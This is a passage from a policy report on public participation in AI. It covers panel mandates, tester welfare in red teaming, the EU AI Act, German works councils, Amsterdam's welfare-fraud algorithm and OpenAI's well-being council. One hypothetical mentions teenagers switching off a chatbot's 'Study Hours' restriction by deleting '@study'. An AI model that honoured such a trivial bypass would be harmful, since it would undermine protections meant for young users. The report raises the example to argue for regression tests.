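Margaret Colling, the retired librarian on the Public Voices in AI panel, had also served on the People's Panel on AI, which met alongside Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. After that panel's four days of learning, she told Computer Weekly that she "would never have expected to have any cohesive opinions" on such a technical subject. She was later listed as a speaker for a session on AI research. Other members of the 2023 panel spoke at an industry summit on digital ethics (Connected by Data, 2024).

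Members with this much practice know the vocabulary and are harder to dismiss. But once they have learned what a "confidence score" is, they may no longer notice that the term confuses other people.

Members who serve for a long time don't necessarily all come to agree with the experts. Members of the Public Voices in AI panel say some of them became more optimistic about AI and others more concerned. Manchester's terms provide for rotation, yearly reviews of members' involvement and yearly retraining. A developer could also show each new product to a few people who have never sat on a panel, then have experienced members question the developer's staff about what confused the newcomers.

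### Payment, access and young members

Under the Manchester terms, members should earn the same rate as a university researcher, and never less than the living wage. They can also claim travel costs and request money for childcare. The terms allow payment in high-street vouchers, which are easy to hand out but can't be used for rent. Before a benefits office pays claimants, it should check that the money won't reduce their benefits. Payment should be the same whether or not the developer likes the advice.

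Meeting on Zoom saves travel, but members need a device, a connection and somewhere private to talk. Some members of the Public Voices in AI panel choose not to have a smartphone. A 50-page information pack is hard for people who read slowly, and scanned pages are hard for people who use a screen reader. Sending a short version early, with a recording, would help both groups. The Commission's panel had live interpretation so that people could speak their preferred European language.

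There is little evidence on how best to train children for this work. Teenagers on a panel with adults could meet by themselves first, because a 14-year-old may not contradict a room of adults. Someone who doesn't work on the product should be responsible for the teenagers' safety. Before the first meeting, that person should explain what they would have to pass on if a teenager told them about being in danger. Even when a parent has given permission, the teenager should be free to leave.

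### Testing for suicide, abuse and discrimination

Red teaming can require people to spend hours getting a chatbot to give cruel or dangerous answers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this differs from content moderation because testers have to help produce the material. They cite research in which testers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. However, testers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

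Pendse and colleagues suggest protecting testers with practices from other professions. After a performance, actors "de-role" by using routines to separate themselves from the character and talking about the experience with others. Social workers do better with varied cases, so managers could rotate testers between subjects. Journalists limit their exposure to distressing images. Confidentiality agreements can cut testers off from support, but Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may not cover feelings. If so, testers at different companies could talk to each other about how the work affects them.

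These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from other jobs. De-roling may also work less well for affected people. An actor can remind himself that he isn't the murderer he plays, but a woman who tests a chatbot with the messages she would have sent when she was suicidal is playing herself. She could instead review transcripts or tell a professional tester what to type.

*PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for people who offer support in online mental health communities, describes basic precautions for participants who read posts about suicide and depression. The researchers warned them beforehand, let them pause, skip anything or withdraw without penalty, and afterwards gave everyone information about professional help. Interviewers were ready to stop if anyone became distressed, but nobody did. One study with a few participants can't show that the precautions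 prevented distress, and testers who return every week need more support than information about professional help.

Teenagers on a safety panel can explain the slang their friends use and how they would hint at trouble without naming it. Trained adults can write and run the tests, because teenagers shouldn't have to get a chatbot to discuss suicide methods in order to join the panel.

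## What participants are allowed to see, say and stop

A claimant who understands a fraud detector's errors still needs a way to make the benefits office act on what she knows. Whether she has one depends on her panel's mandate, meaning its written or customary powers. A mandate can include up to seven separate powers: to be told about a system before launch, to see test results, to set the agenda, to publish advice, to receive a reasoned reply, to delay a launch and to veto it. People often sum up a mandate in one word, such as "advisory", which doesn't specify which of these powers the panel has.

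### Two panels called "advisory"

Suppose two cities, Easton and Weston, are buying the same fraud detector, and each has an advisory panel of claimants. Neither panel can delay or veto the launch, but the panels differ in everything else they are allowed to do.

| Power | Easton's panel | Weston's panel |
|---|---|---|
| To be told before launch | Hears about the software before the city signs a contract | Hears about it two weeks before launch |
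| To see test results | Gets the error rates for different groups of claimants | Gets a presentation from the supplier |
| To set the agenda | Any three members can add an item | Answers the questions officials send |
| To publish | Puts its advice online when it chooses | Needs the city's permission |
| To receive a reasoned reply | Gets a written answer to each recommendation within 30 days | Gets a letter of thanks |
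| To delay | No | No |
| To veto | No | No |

Easton's panel can influence decisions without a veto. If the tests show that the software wrongly flags single parents twice as often as other claimants, members can put this on the agenda and publish their objection, and officials who go ahead anyway must explain why in writing. An official who has to sign that explanation may prefer to fix the software. Weston's panel might never learn about the problem, and a member who suspected it from her own experience could raise it only if officials asked a relevant question.

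The powers to publish and to veto also depend on access to information. A panel that can't see test results has little to publish and little basis for deciding which systems to veto. Easton's mandate is probably better for finding faults than Weston's would be, even if Weston added a veto.

Control of the agenda is easy to overlook because it seldom looks like a restriction. Kallina and colleagues asked AI practitioners who decided how widely to involve other people in a project. Forty-four percent named the developer team, and 35 percent each named senior executives and the company's lawyers. If these people also choose the questions, a panel can spend its meetings on the layout of a letter and never discuss how many claimants the software should flag.

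Unlike a veto, a delay ends on a set date or when the developer meets a condition. A panel of twelve people might be able to delay a launch until the developer has fixed a fault and repeated the test. This protects claimants from a rushed launch without letting the panel block the software permanently.

### The duty to reply

A duty to reply requires a developer to answer advice and give reasons for rejecting it. To be useful, the reply has to address each recommendation separately and arrive while the panel can still respond. If the panel asks officials to telephone people before suspending their payments, the city might answer that calls would take two extra staff and that letters already reach 95 percent of claimants. Members can then check both figures and propose a cheaper version, such as calling only people with children, which they couldn't do if the city said only that it values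 their feedback.

In Belgium's German-speaking community, the law requires politicians to discuss the recommendations of the permanent citizens' assembly with its members in public, and to justify any recommendation they reject. Few AI developers have accepted a duty this demanding.

European data-protection law requires an organisation to assess the impact before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, by Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, points out that the organisation must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". This duty already covers many fraud-detection systems. Under guidelines that European data-protection regulators adopted in 2017, the organisation should also record its reasons if it goes against those views or decides not to ask for them. But the reasons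 go into the organisation's own file, and the people who gave their views have no automatic right to read them.

A supplier that must reply to a panel's suggestions may still give poor reasons for rejecting them. It can call every unwelcome suggestion technically infeasible, and a panel without test results or its own expert will find that hard to dispute.

### The participation ledger

A developer that accepts advice may still lose track of it when staff leave or a supplier replaces the model. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger" to prevent this. The ledger is a shared digital record that links each piece of advice to the resulting changes and to tests of whether those changes still work.

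Mushkani's worked example is an image generator that a city uses to consult residents about public spaces. At a workshop, participants notice that its pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The process then runs as follows:

1. A facilitator records the complaint, the prompt that caused it, and the terms on which the participants agreed to its use and were paid.
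2. Engineers change the tool's standard prompt and its output checks, and link that change to the complaint.
3. They add a repeatable test, with a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants defined.
4. The current version of the model passes, and the city starts using it.
5. A later version fails the same test, so a community "steward" issues a voucher that pauses image generation in the city's tool until engineers repair it.
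6. The people who contributed the test receive credit for catching the fault, which the city can convert into payment.

The test is the most valuable part of this because engineers can run it automatically on every new version, while advice in meeting minutes is easy to forget. For example, if teenagers had discovered that deleting "@study" from a message switched off Study Hours, a test could have checked every later release for that fault.

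The voucher lets the steward impose a delay, but only inside the organisation that has agreed to honour it. A city could pause its own image generator but could not control what the supplier sells elsewhere. Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger is not a legal instrument, and offers a model contract clause that requires a supplier to deliver an up-to-date ledger with every release and treats failure to do so as a serious breach. The clause would work better for a city, which can put it into its purchasing terms, than for a teenager using a chatbot under terms the company wrote.

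The proposal requires engineers to link each change to the advice behind it, but it doesn't require them to reply to other advice or explain why they didn't act on it. Someone reading the ledger could find a complaint with no linked change and not know whether the engineers rejected it, forgot it or put it off. Requiring a signed entry with reasons for every rejection would fix this fairly easily.

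Engineers could also leave out an embarrassing link. Mushkani suggests letting stewards sign off on changes, and refusing to release any change that has no linked test. A permanent record creates risks for participants as well, particularly if they depend on the organisation they criticise. The ledger therefore allows pseudonyms, and credit can go to a group instead of a named person.

Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani has only checked that sample entries fit its data format and compared the published documents of four urban AI projects with its requirements. Three projects explained clearly how they had recruited participants, but only one set out its payment terms, and none fully documented how particular contributions had led to particular changes. Mushkani had co-written papers on three of the four, so the criticism comes partly from an insider, and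 even researchers who cared about participation had failed to keep these records.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use in hiring and public bodies use to decide on benefits. It has 180 recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that explain the law but aren't binding. Ullstein and colleagues searched them all for passages about participation by people who use or are affected by AI systems, and found 12. Eight suggest informing people and five suggest consulting or involving them, with one suggesting both.

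A comparison of these recitals with the binding articles showed that most of the suggestions about informing people had become duties, but the suggestions about consulting them had not. For example, one recital proposes that developers involve outside stakeholders, when relevant, in choosing how to reduce risks, but the article on risk management doesn't include this proposal. Only the article on voluntary codes of conduct expressly encourages stakeholders to take part in design.

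The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment would be an obvious place for consultation. Before they first use certain high-risk systems, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers must describe who will be affected, how they might be harmed and what will happen if things go wrong. They must then notify a regulator. The relevant recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, suggests that they "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil-society organisations.

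The word "could" leaves the choice to the organisation, which might consult only experts. That seems likely where the motive is legal risk. Five of the ten practitioners interviewed by Kallina and colleagues gave legal considerations as a reason for involving other people, and one described asking specialists for "their professional OK".

Workers have a firmer right, because employers must tell them and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Of the seven powers, this gives workers only the right to be told, so employers don't have to share test results or ask whether workers object.

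None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

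Some people will wait longer because systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A city that launches a fraud detector in the summer of 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the Act required a rights assessment.

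The 2026 regulation also lets organisations reuse parts of their data-protection assessment in the rights assessment, and requires the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire that simplifies the rights assessment. It adds no duty to consult, but the reuse could help slightly, because an organisation that sought claimants' views for the data-protection assessment could include them in the rights assessment.

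The official questionnaire for the rights assessment could matter more. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the European Commission to consult the public while drafting it. *Proposing PaFRIA* describes a participatory way to do the assessment and notes that no official questionnaire existed at the time. If the form included a question about which affected people an organisation had consulted and what it had changed as a result, some organisations would probably consult people to avoid leaving the answer blank. Others would hold a token meeting, but a regulator would at least have an answer to check.

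### The EU's advisory forum

The AI Act also created an advisory forum, which gives outsiders a formal role in how the EU applies the law. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, universities and industry. They serve two-year terms, renewable once, and elect their own co-chairs. Five bodies are permanent members, including the EU's rights and cybersecurity agencies.

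The forum has little control over what it gives opinions on, because its members provide opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board, a body of national representatives, asks for them. It also deals with the law in general, so a claimant can't ask it to examine a particular city's fraud detector.

The EU AI Act Advisory Forum also missed some early decisions. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission didn't appoint the members until June 2026. By then, more than 35 civil-society organisations and researchers had complained about the delay in a letter coordinated by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026). ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) points out that the forum therefore couldn't advise on the 2026 regulation or on guidelines for high-risk systems. Its members could have had useful advice on the postponement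 of the rights assessment, among other subjects.

ECNL counts 36 members from registered non-profits and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest. ECNL has a seat on the forum and wants civil society to have more weight there. Its count is also rough, because a trade association can register as a non-profit and a university researcher may work closely with affected people.

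### Platforms, human-rights assessments and US agencies

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create, such as harm to children or to people's rights. Under Recital 90, they should test their assumptions with the groups most affected and, where appropriate, involve representatives of users and other affected groups, for example through surveys, focus groups or round tables. The recital isn't binding, but they must publish information about any consultations they hold.

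This matters for chatbots too, because under the 2026 regulation, regulators examining an AI system that is, or is part of, a very large platform start with the platform's risk assessment. A company could say in that document that it had consulted teenagers, and outsiders could then ask what the teenagers had said. Civil-society groups that reviewed the first risk reports complained that the platforms gave little sign of meaningful consultation. Platforms have to describe consultations only if they held any.

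The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, gives more detailed instructions in HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of governments adopted the method in November 2024. A team first analyses the system's setting to see how serious the risks might be. It then plans whom to involve, assesses the harms in detail and draws up measures to prevent or repair them. The team revisits these steps as the system changes.

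The team plans whom to involve by identifying the people a system could affect, considering what its members might miss because of their backgrounds, and deciding what it wants from the consultation before choosing a method. For a fraud detector, a team of salaried engineers might realise that none of them knows what it is like to lose benefits for a month. HUDERIA is the most practical of these European texts for anyone who wants to consult people, but no one has to use it, and there is little evidence yet on whether it changes systems.

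Ullstein and colleagues note that a 2023 US executive order told federal agencies to engage with affected communities to prevent discrimination. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. One of these practices is to consult end users and the public and take account of their feedback. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place, and were to stop using systems that did not meet them unless they had a waiver.

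The guidance that this memo replaced told agencies to consult "affected communities", including underserved ones. The change in wording could matter a lot, because the end users of a fraud detector are the caseworkers who read its scores. An agency could consult them, invite public comments through a website and never speak to anyone the software had flagged. Neither version gave the people consulted a right to delay a system or receive a reply.

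The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would require companies assessing the impact of their algorithms to "meaningfully consult" relevant stakeholders, including through participatory design, according to Ullstein and colleagues. Versions of the bill have existed since 2019.

### German works councils

Employees in Germany have much stronger powers. In any private workplace with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them to the employer. The council has a right of co-determination on some subjects, which means the employer can't act without its agreement. These subjects include introducing and using technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

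Suppose a call centre wants software that scores how friendly its staff sound. The Works Constitution Act takes the employer through several steps:

1. The employer tells the council about the plan in good time, provides the relevant documents and discusses the likely effects on staff while it can still change the plan.
2. The council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the council no longer has to prove that it needs one. It still has to agree the details with the employer, such as the fee.
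3. The two sides negotiate an agreement. It might let managers see average scores for a team but not for individuals, ban the use of scores in dismissals and require the employer to delete recordings after a month.
4. If they can't agree, either side can go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. If the members remain deadlocked, the chair casts the deciding vote, and the committee's decision is binding.
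5. If the employer starts using the software without an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

The council therefore has a strong power to delay the software but not quite a veto, because the committee can approve it over the council's objections. This addresses one of the main worries about giving panels a veto, which is that they could block software forever by refusing to negotiate. The employer still can't ignore the council, and both sides have a reason to settle because neither knows what the chair will decide.

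German law refers to technology "intended" to monitor employees, but the Federal Labour Court applies it to technology capable of doing so, whatever the employer's intentions. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so councils can negotiate over much of it.

A German works council's right to stop a technology depends on whether the employer can use it to monitor staff. In one case, a company let its staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own private accounts, and its works council went to court to stop this. The Hamburg labour court rejected the council's request in January 2024, largely because the employer couldn't see what employees typed and so couldn't use the chatbot to monitor them. The council may also have worried about the quality of the work or about jobs, but those concerns didn't give it the right to stop the chatbot. Employers can sometimes avoid the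 strongest form of co-determination by choosing a set-up that gives them no data about individuals, which also benefits employees.

The right also belongs only to employees. Staff councils in public offices have similar powers under separate laws, so caseworkers' representatives in a German benefits office could delay a fraud detector because it records how quickly caseworkers handle files. The claimants it scores have no such power, although a wrong score could make them lose their income.

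Surveys by Germany's Institute for Employment Research find works councils in fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces, but those workplaces tend to be large, so councils represent roughly two-fifths of employees. There is less evidence on how councils use their powers over AI. Most agreements on software are not made public, and nobody publishes a full count of how often councils call in an AI expert or take a dispute about AI to conciliation.

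*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) uses data on German workplaces to examine how works councils affect the use of digital technology in general. Workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average, but councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. This fits the idea that councils resist technology that threatens staff and welcome technology that reduces physical strain. However, workplaces with and without councils differ in many other ways, and the study predates today's chatbots. It also measured how much technology firms had, not whether the terms of its use were fairer.

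Legal powers also need people willing to use them. A works council with an overworked chair, for example, may sign whatever the employer drafts. Ullstein and colleagues cite Kraft and Bansler, who argued in 1992 that the Scandinavian projects to give unions more influence over computers had too little support from workers and unions and changed little in practice.

### City commissions on police surveillance

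About two dozen US cities and counties have passed laws that require public approval before the police acquire surveillance technology, such as number-plate readers, drones or facial recognition software. Some also require a community commission to review the technology first. Oakland, California, set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 and passed a detailed surveillance law in 2018.

When the Oakland police want a new system, they have to write a report on its purpose, cost and likely effects on civil liberties, and propose a policy on who may use it and for what. They present both to the commission at a public meeting. The commission can recommend that the city council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, the police can go to the council anyway.

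The elected council then decides, and may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the policy protects civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The police must also report every year on how they have used the technology, so the commission can review it again with data from actual use.

Oakland's commission has fairly strong versions of the first four of the seven powers. It can delay a purchase for up to 90 days but cannot veto it. An elected council makes the final decision, much as in the arrangement suggested earlier for Northtown. Few AI panels routinely receive a written impact report and a draft policy.

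The mayor and councillors appoint the commission's nine members, and the law encourages them to choose people with backgrounds in fields such as privacy law, auditing, computer security, policing and civil liberties. In this report's terms, the commission is closer to an expert council of local residents than to a panel of people the police have watched. A young man whom officers stop repeatedly because of a faulty number-plate match can speak at its public meetings, but the commission has no seat reserved for someone like him.

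San Diego's city council can approve surveillance technology over the objections of its Privacy Advisory Board. The city passed a surveillance law in 2022. The following year, the board recommended rejecting a police plan for streetlights with cameras and number-plate readers, but the council approved it anyway. The board's objections were public, so voters could judge the council's decision.

One such case can't show how often commissions change a purchase. Commissions may also have the most influence before a vote, because a police department that expects hard questions may narrow its policy or drop a proposal before submitting it. To measure this, researchers would need to compare early drafts with final policies, or compare purchases in similar cities with and without a commission.

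Commissions can also miss AI that officials don't recognise as AI. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), Young, Katell and Krafft examined Seattle's surveillance law and similar efforts in five other cities. They found that, in some notable cases, government employees did not realise that technologies under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. A commission's right to be told before launch is much less useful if the officials who have to tell it don't know they have bought AI. Asking suppliers to declare any machine learning in their products would be an easy partial remedy.

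### Consumer and patient seats at the FDA

In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, announced a Digital Health Advisory Committee to advise it on technologies such as AI, apps and wearable sensors. The committee first met in November 2024 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI, and a year later it considered such devices for mental health.

Most members of the FDA committee are specialists. It has a core of nine voting members, and its charter allows for a voting member identified with consumer interests. Consumer organisations can recommend people for this role, but candidates must be "technically qualified", which in practice means they can follow scientific evidence and discuss risks and benefits. The FDA also recruits patients and carers with experience of an illness to join its committees for particular meetings.

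A patient representative has lived experience that the consumer representative may lack, but she might not see the committee's documents until a few weeks before the meeting. Doctors, engineers and researchers heavily outnumber both representatives.

The committee is open to the public but has little control over its work. The FDA must normally announce meetings in advance, hold them in public and leave time for members of the public to speak. But a federal official approves the agenda, and FDA staff write the questions. For the 2025 meeting they asked members to consider an imaginary AI therapist for adults with depression, and then variations on it, including a version for children. This made the discussion more concrete than a general debate about chatbots. But because the device was imaginary, members discussed the conditions for approving a type of device and did not decide on a real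 one.

The FDA can reject the committee's advice. Its older committees, which advise on individual drugs, offer some evidence of how often it does so. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA approved the drug after 97 percent of favourable votes, but declined to approve it after only 67 percent of unfavourable ones.

Even the 97 percent doesn't measure influence, because the FDA's own scientists read the same trials and would often have reached the same conclusion without a vote. The figures also describe whole committees, whose members are mostly specialists. To learn what the lay members add, researchers could check whether concerns that only the consumer or patient representative raised later appeared in the FDA's guidance or in its conditions for a device.

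## What happened when panels objected to an AI product

A developer can do what a panel advised without being influenced by it, as the FDA's approval votes show. To judge a panel's influence, an observer needs to know what the developer planned before hearing the advice, what the panel said and what changed afterward, and has to ask whether something else would have caused the same change.

It is usually hardest to tell whether a panel's objection caused the company's decision. Suppose a panel objects to a chatbot feature in January, and in March the company's lawyers find that the feature is illegal and cancel it. The panel had a great deal of influence on the cancellation if the lawyers reviewed the feature only because it complained, but if they would have found the problem anyway, the panel was right and had no influence. Without access to the company's emails, outsiders can't tell which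 happened.

This test can also underrate a panel. Some of the panel's influence may come before anyone asks for its view, as with the surveillance commissions. A panel that only speeds up a cancellation still spares people some months of a bad product.

Few open disputes of this kind are on record, and those that reach the press are probably more bitter than most. Amsterdam's welfare department, OpenAI, the police supplier Axon and the foundation behind Wikipedia each faced a clear objection to an AI product, and enough is public about each case to apply the test.

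### Amsterdam's participation council

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check applications for social assistance and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to interviews and visit their homes unannounced. The city wanted an algorithm called Slimme Check (Smart Check) to choose which applications to investigate. Officials hoped it would spare 125 residents an investigation and save €2.4 million a year, according to *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025), the French translation of an MIT Technology Review investigation.

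Engineers trained the model on 3,400 past applications. The version they later tested used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and whether she had claimed before, to calculate a risk score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city already had a standing panel that could examine the plan, the Participatieraad, or participation council. It had up to 15 members, who were citizens and representatives of interest groups, including people on benefits. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council could give advice without being asked. In late 2021 the project team gave members a detailed presentation on the algorithm's purpose, its data and the team's analysis of bias, and answered their questions. Two more meetings didn't persuade them. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for the city's claimants for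 decades, told Braun and colleagues that the council had distrusted the system from the start.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch very few people, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

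Engineers could fix the complaint about birth years by deleting a variable, but the other complaints were reasons not to have the system at all. The city removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and went ahead with it.

The council probably changed the design. When the team made its presentation, it had already analysed the model for bias and age was still in the model, but age was removed after the discussions. The sources disagree about when. Braun and colleagues place the removal before the March advice, while the city's account mentions it afterwards. The team might eventually have dropped age without prompting, because it deliberately left out sex and nationality, but the council at least made it happen sooner.

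The council also raised serious objections that most of the city's other advisers hadn't. The city's data-protection officer, its data-protection commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. If officials had consulted only those three, they would have concluded that nobody seriously objected.

### Bias that changed direction

Deleting a suspicious variable doesn't guarantee a fair model, because other data can carry the same information. To check for bias, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the model and its results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Its figures for the original model show how much the answer depends on what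 counts as bias:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because a flag against them was more often a mistake. If two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, making a model fairer on one of these measures generally makes it less fair on another, so somebody has to choose between the measures.

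City officials chose the second measure so that each group would bear an equal share of needless investigations. That was sensible, since needless investigations are what hurt people. But claimants could have judged how to share that burden at least as well as officials, because the question requires no engineering knowledge. The participation council had stopped cooperating by the time the team began correcting the model. Its refusal was clear, but it left claimants with no say in later decisions.

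The team corrected the model by changing how much weight each past case had in its training. Among applications that had deserved an investigation, the team increased the weight of those from people with Western nationalities and reduced the weight of the rest. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved one. This removed most of the difference between nationalities in the test data, but it also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which nobody had tried to close.

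The city then tried the model on new applications, this time followed by real investigations. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The original model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

Accounts of this pilot conflict, both on when it took place and on whether the model did better than staff. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* gives one version, and the other sources give three more:

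| Source | Dates of the pilot in 2023 | Model compared with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Openresearch.amsterdam | April to August | Appeared better, with fewer false alarms |
| Algorithm Register | April to July | Better |
| Lighthouse Reports | June to August | More investigations, and barely any change in how often they were warranted |
| Braun and colleagues | From March | More investigations, and no better at choosing them |

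The register's claim is the easiest to set aside because the city wrote it before it had the results. It probably rests on the earlier test, in which the model seemed 20 percent better than staff at finding applications that needed a check. The disagreement between the city's platform and the journalists is more serious because both describe what happened afterwards. They also disagree about what the model was compared with. Braun and colleagues write that a person examined each of the pilot's 1,600 applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening. If so, the model could be compared only with older figures.

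Lighthouse Reports published its code and data, so its analysis deserves more weight. The analysis still depended on the city to run the tests and return the totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Investigations rose because the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. The city could have raised the cut-off, but this wouldn't have explained the new bias and might not have removed it.

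### Why Amsterdam stopped

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner and researcher advising the city on the project, recommended ending it. He thought the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown the algorithm was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024, probably by mistake, since the newsroom's own technical analysis gives November 2023.

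In its account, the city credits citizen participation with a crucial role in developing the algorithm, and adds that the elected council's concerns reflected those of the participation council. The first claim is fair, given the deleted variables. The second shows that the two councils agreed, but not that the participation council influenced the decision to stop. The city planned a pilot before it heard the advice to stop, and held one afterwards. By November 2023 it had poor results and a critical report from its own adviser. There had also been a recent national scandal, in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and the government resigned. These were sufficient reasons to stop even without the participation council's objections.

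Groot Wassink also had a narrower objection than the council. He stopped the project because the model was biased, whereas the council had objected to scoring every applicant to find a few irregular ones, which even an unbiased model would have done. If the pilot had gone well, the city would presumably have overruled the council and kept the algorithm.

The case also offers some evidence on whether affected people can foresee harms, because the council wrote down its expectations before the pilot. It expected discrimination, and the pilot found some, but the council had singled out age, while the bias Lighthouse Reports measured was against women and Dutch nationals. The council's general expectation was still more accurate than that of the engineers, who had tested the model at length and expected it to be fair.

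Stopping in 2022 would have spared the pilot's applicants a faulty algorithm, but the process would still have been unfair, because the city's own analysis found that caseworkers also tended to pick out women and Dutch nationals wrongly. Amsterdam now relies on those caseworkers again. It has postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times.

As of 2024, the city discontinued the participation council, a standing panel of claimants that would have been well placed to ask where that report is. There's no evidence that it did so because of the advice on Slimme Check, but the members who had spent months learning how the city chooses people to investigate no longer have an official way to question it.

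### OpenAI's well-being council and the erotic mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. No one sits on it as a ChatGPT user. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says members will advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It also says, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but not test results, written replies or a right to publish advice.

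Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He hadn't warned his staff or the council, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The council's influence is easier to measure because the company's plan was public before the council had given any advice on it as a body.

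OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members objected unanimously. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, mindful of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

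The worry about minors was well founded. At times OpenAI's age-estimation software misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI said this error rate was normal for the industry, but with roughly 100 million underage users a week, the software would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

Altman had promised the feature for December 2025, but OpenAI moved it to the first quarter of 2026 and then, in early March, postponed it again. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports that a spokesperson said other work was a higher priority for more users. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that it had shelved the feature indefinitely.

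News reports differ widely in how much credit they give the council. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) doesn't mention it. The article attributes the decision to worried employees and investors, unreliable age checks, and engineers' difficulty training the model to write erotica without also producing scenes of incest and bestiality. One senior employee had left over the plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers among the critics, but suggests that investors may have been decisive. Some of them asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

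In the same week, OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to concentrate on products such as coding assistants. As far as anyone has reported, its well-being advisers had not asked for this. OpenAI was already dropping side projects, so it could have dropped the product they objected to for the same reason.

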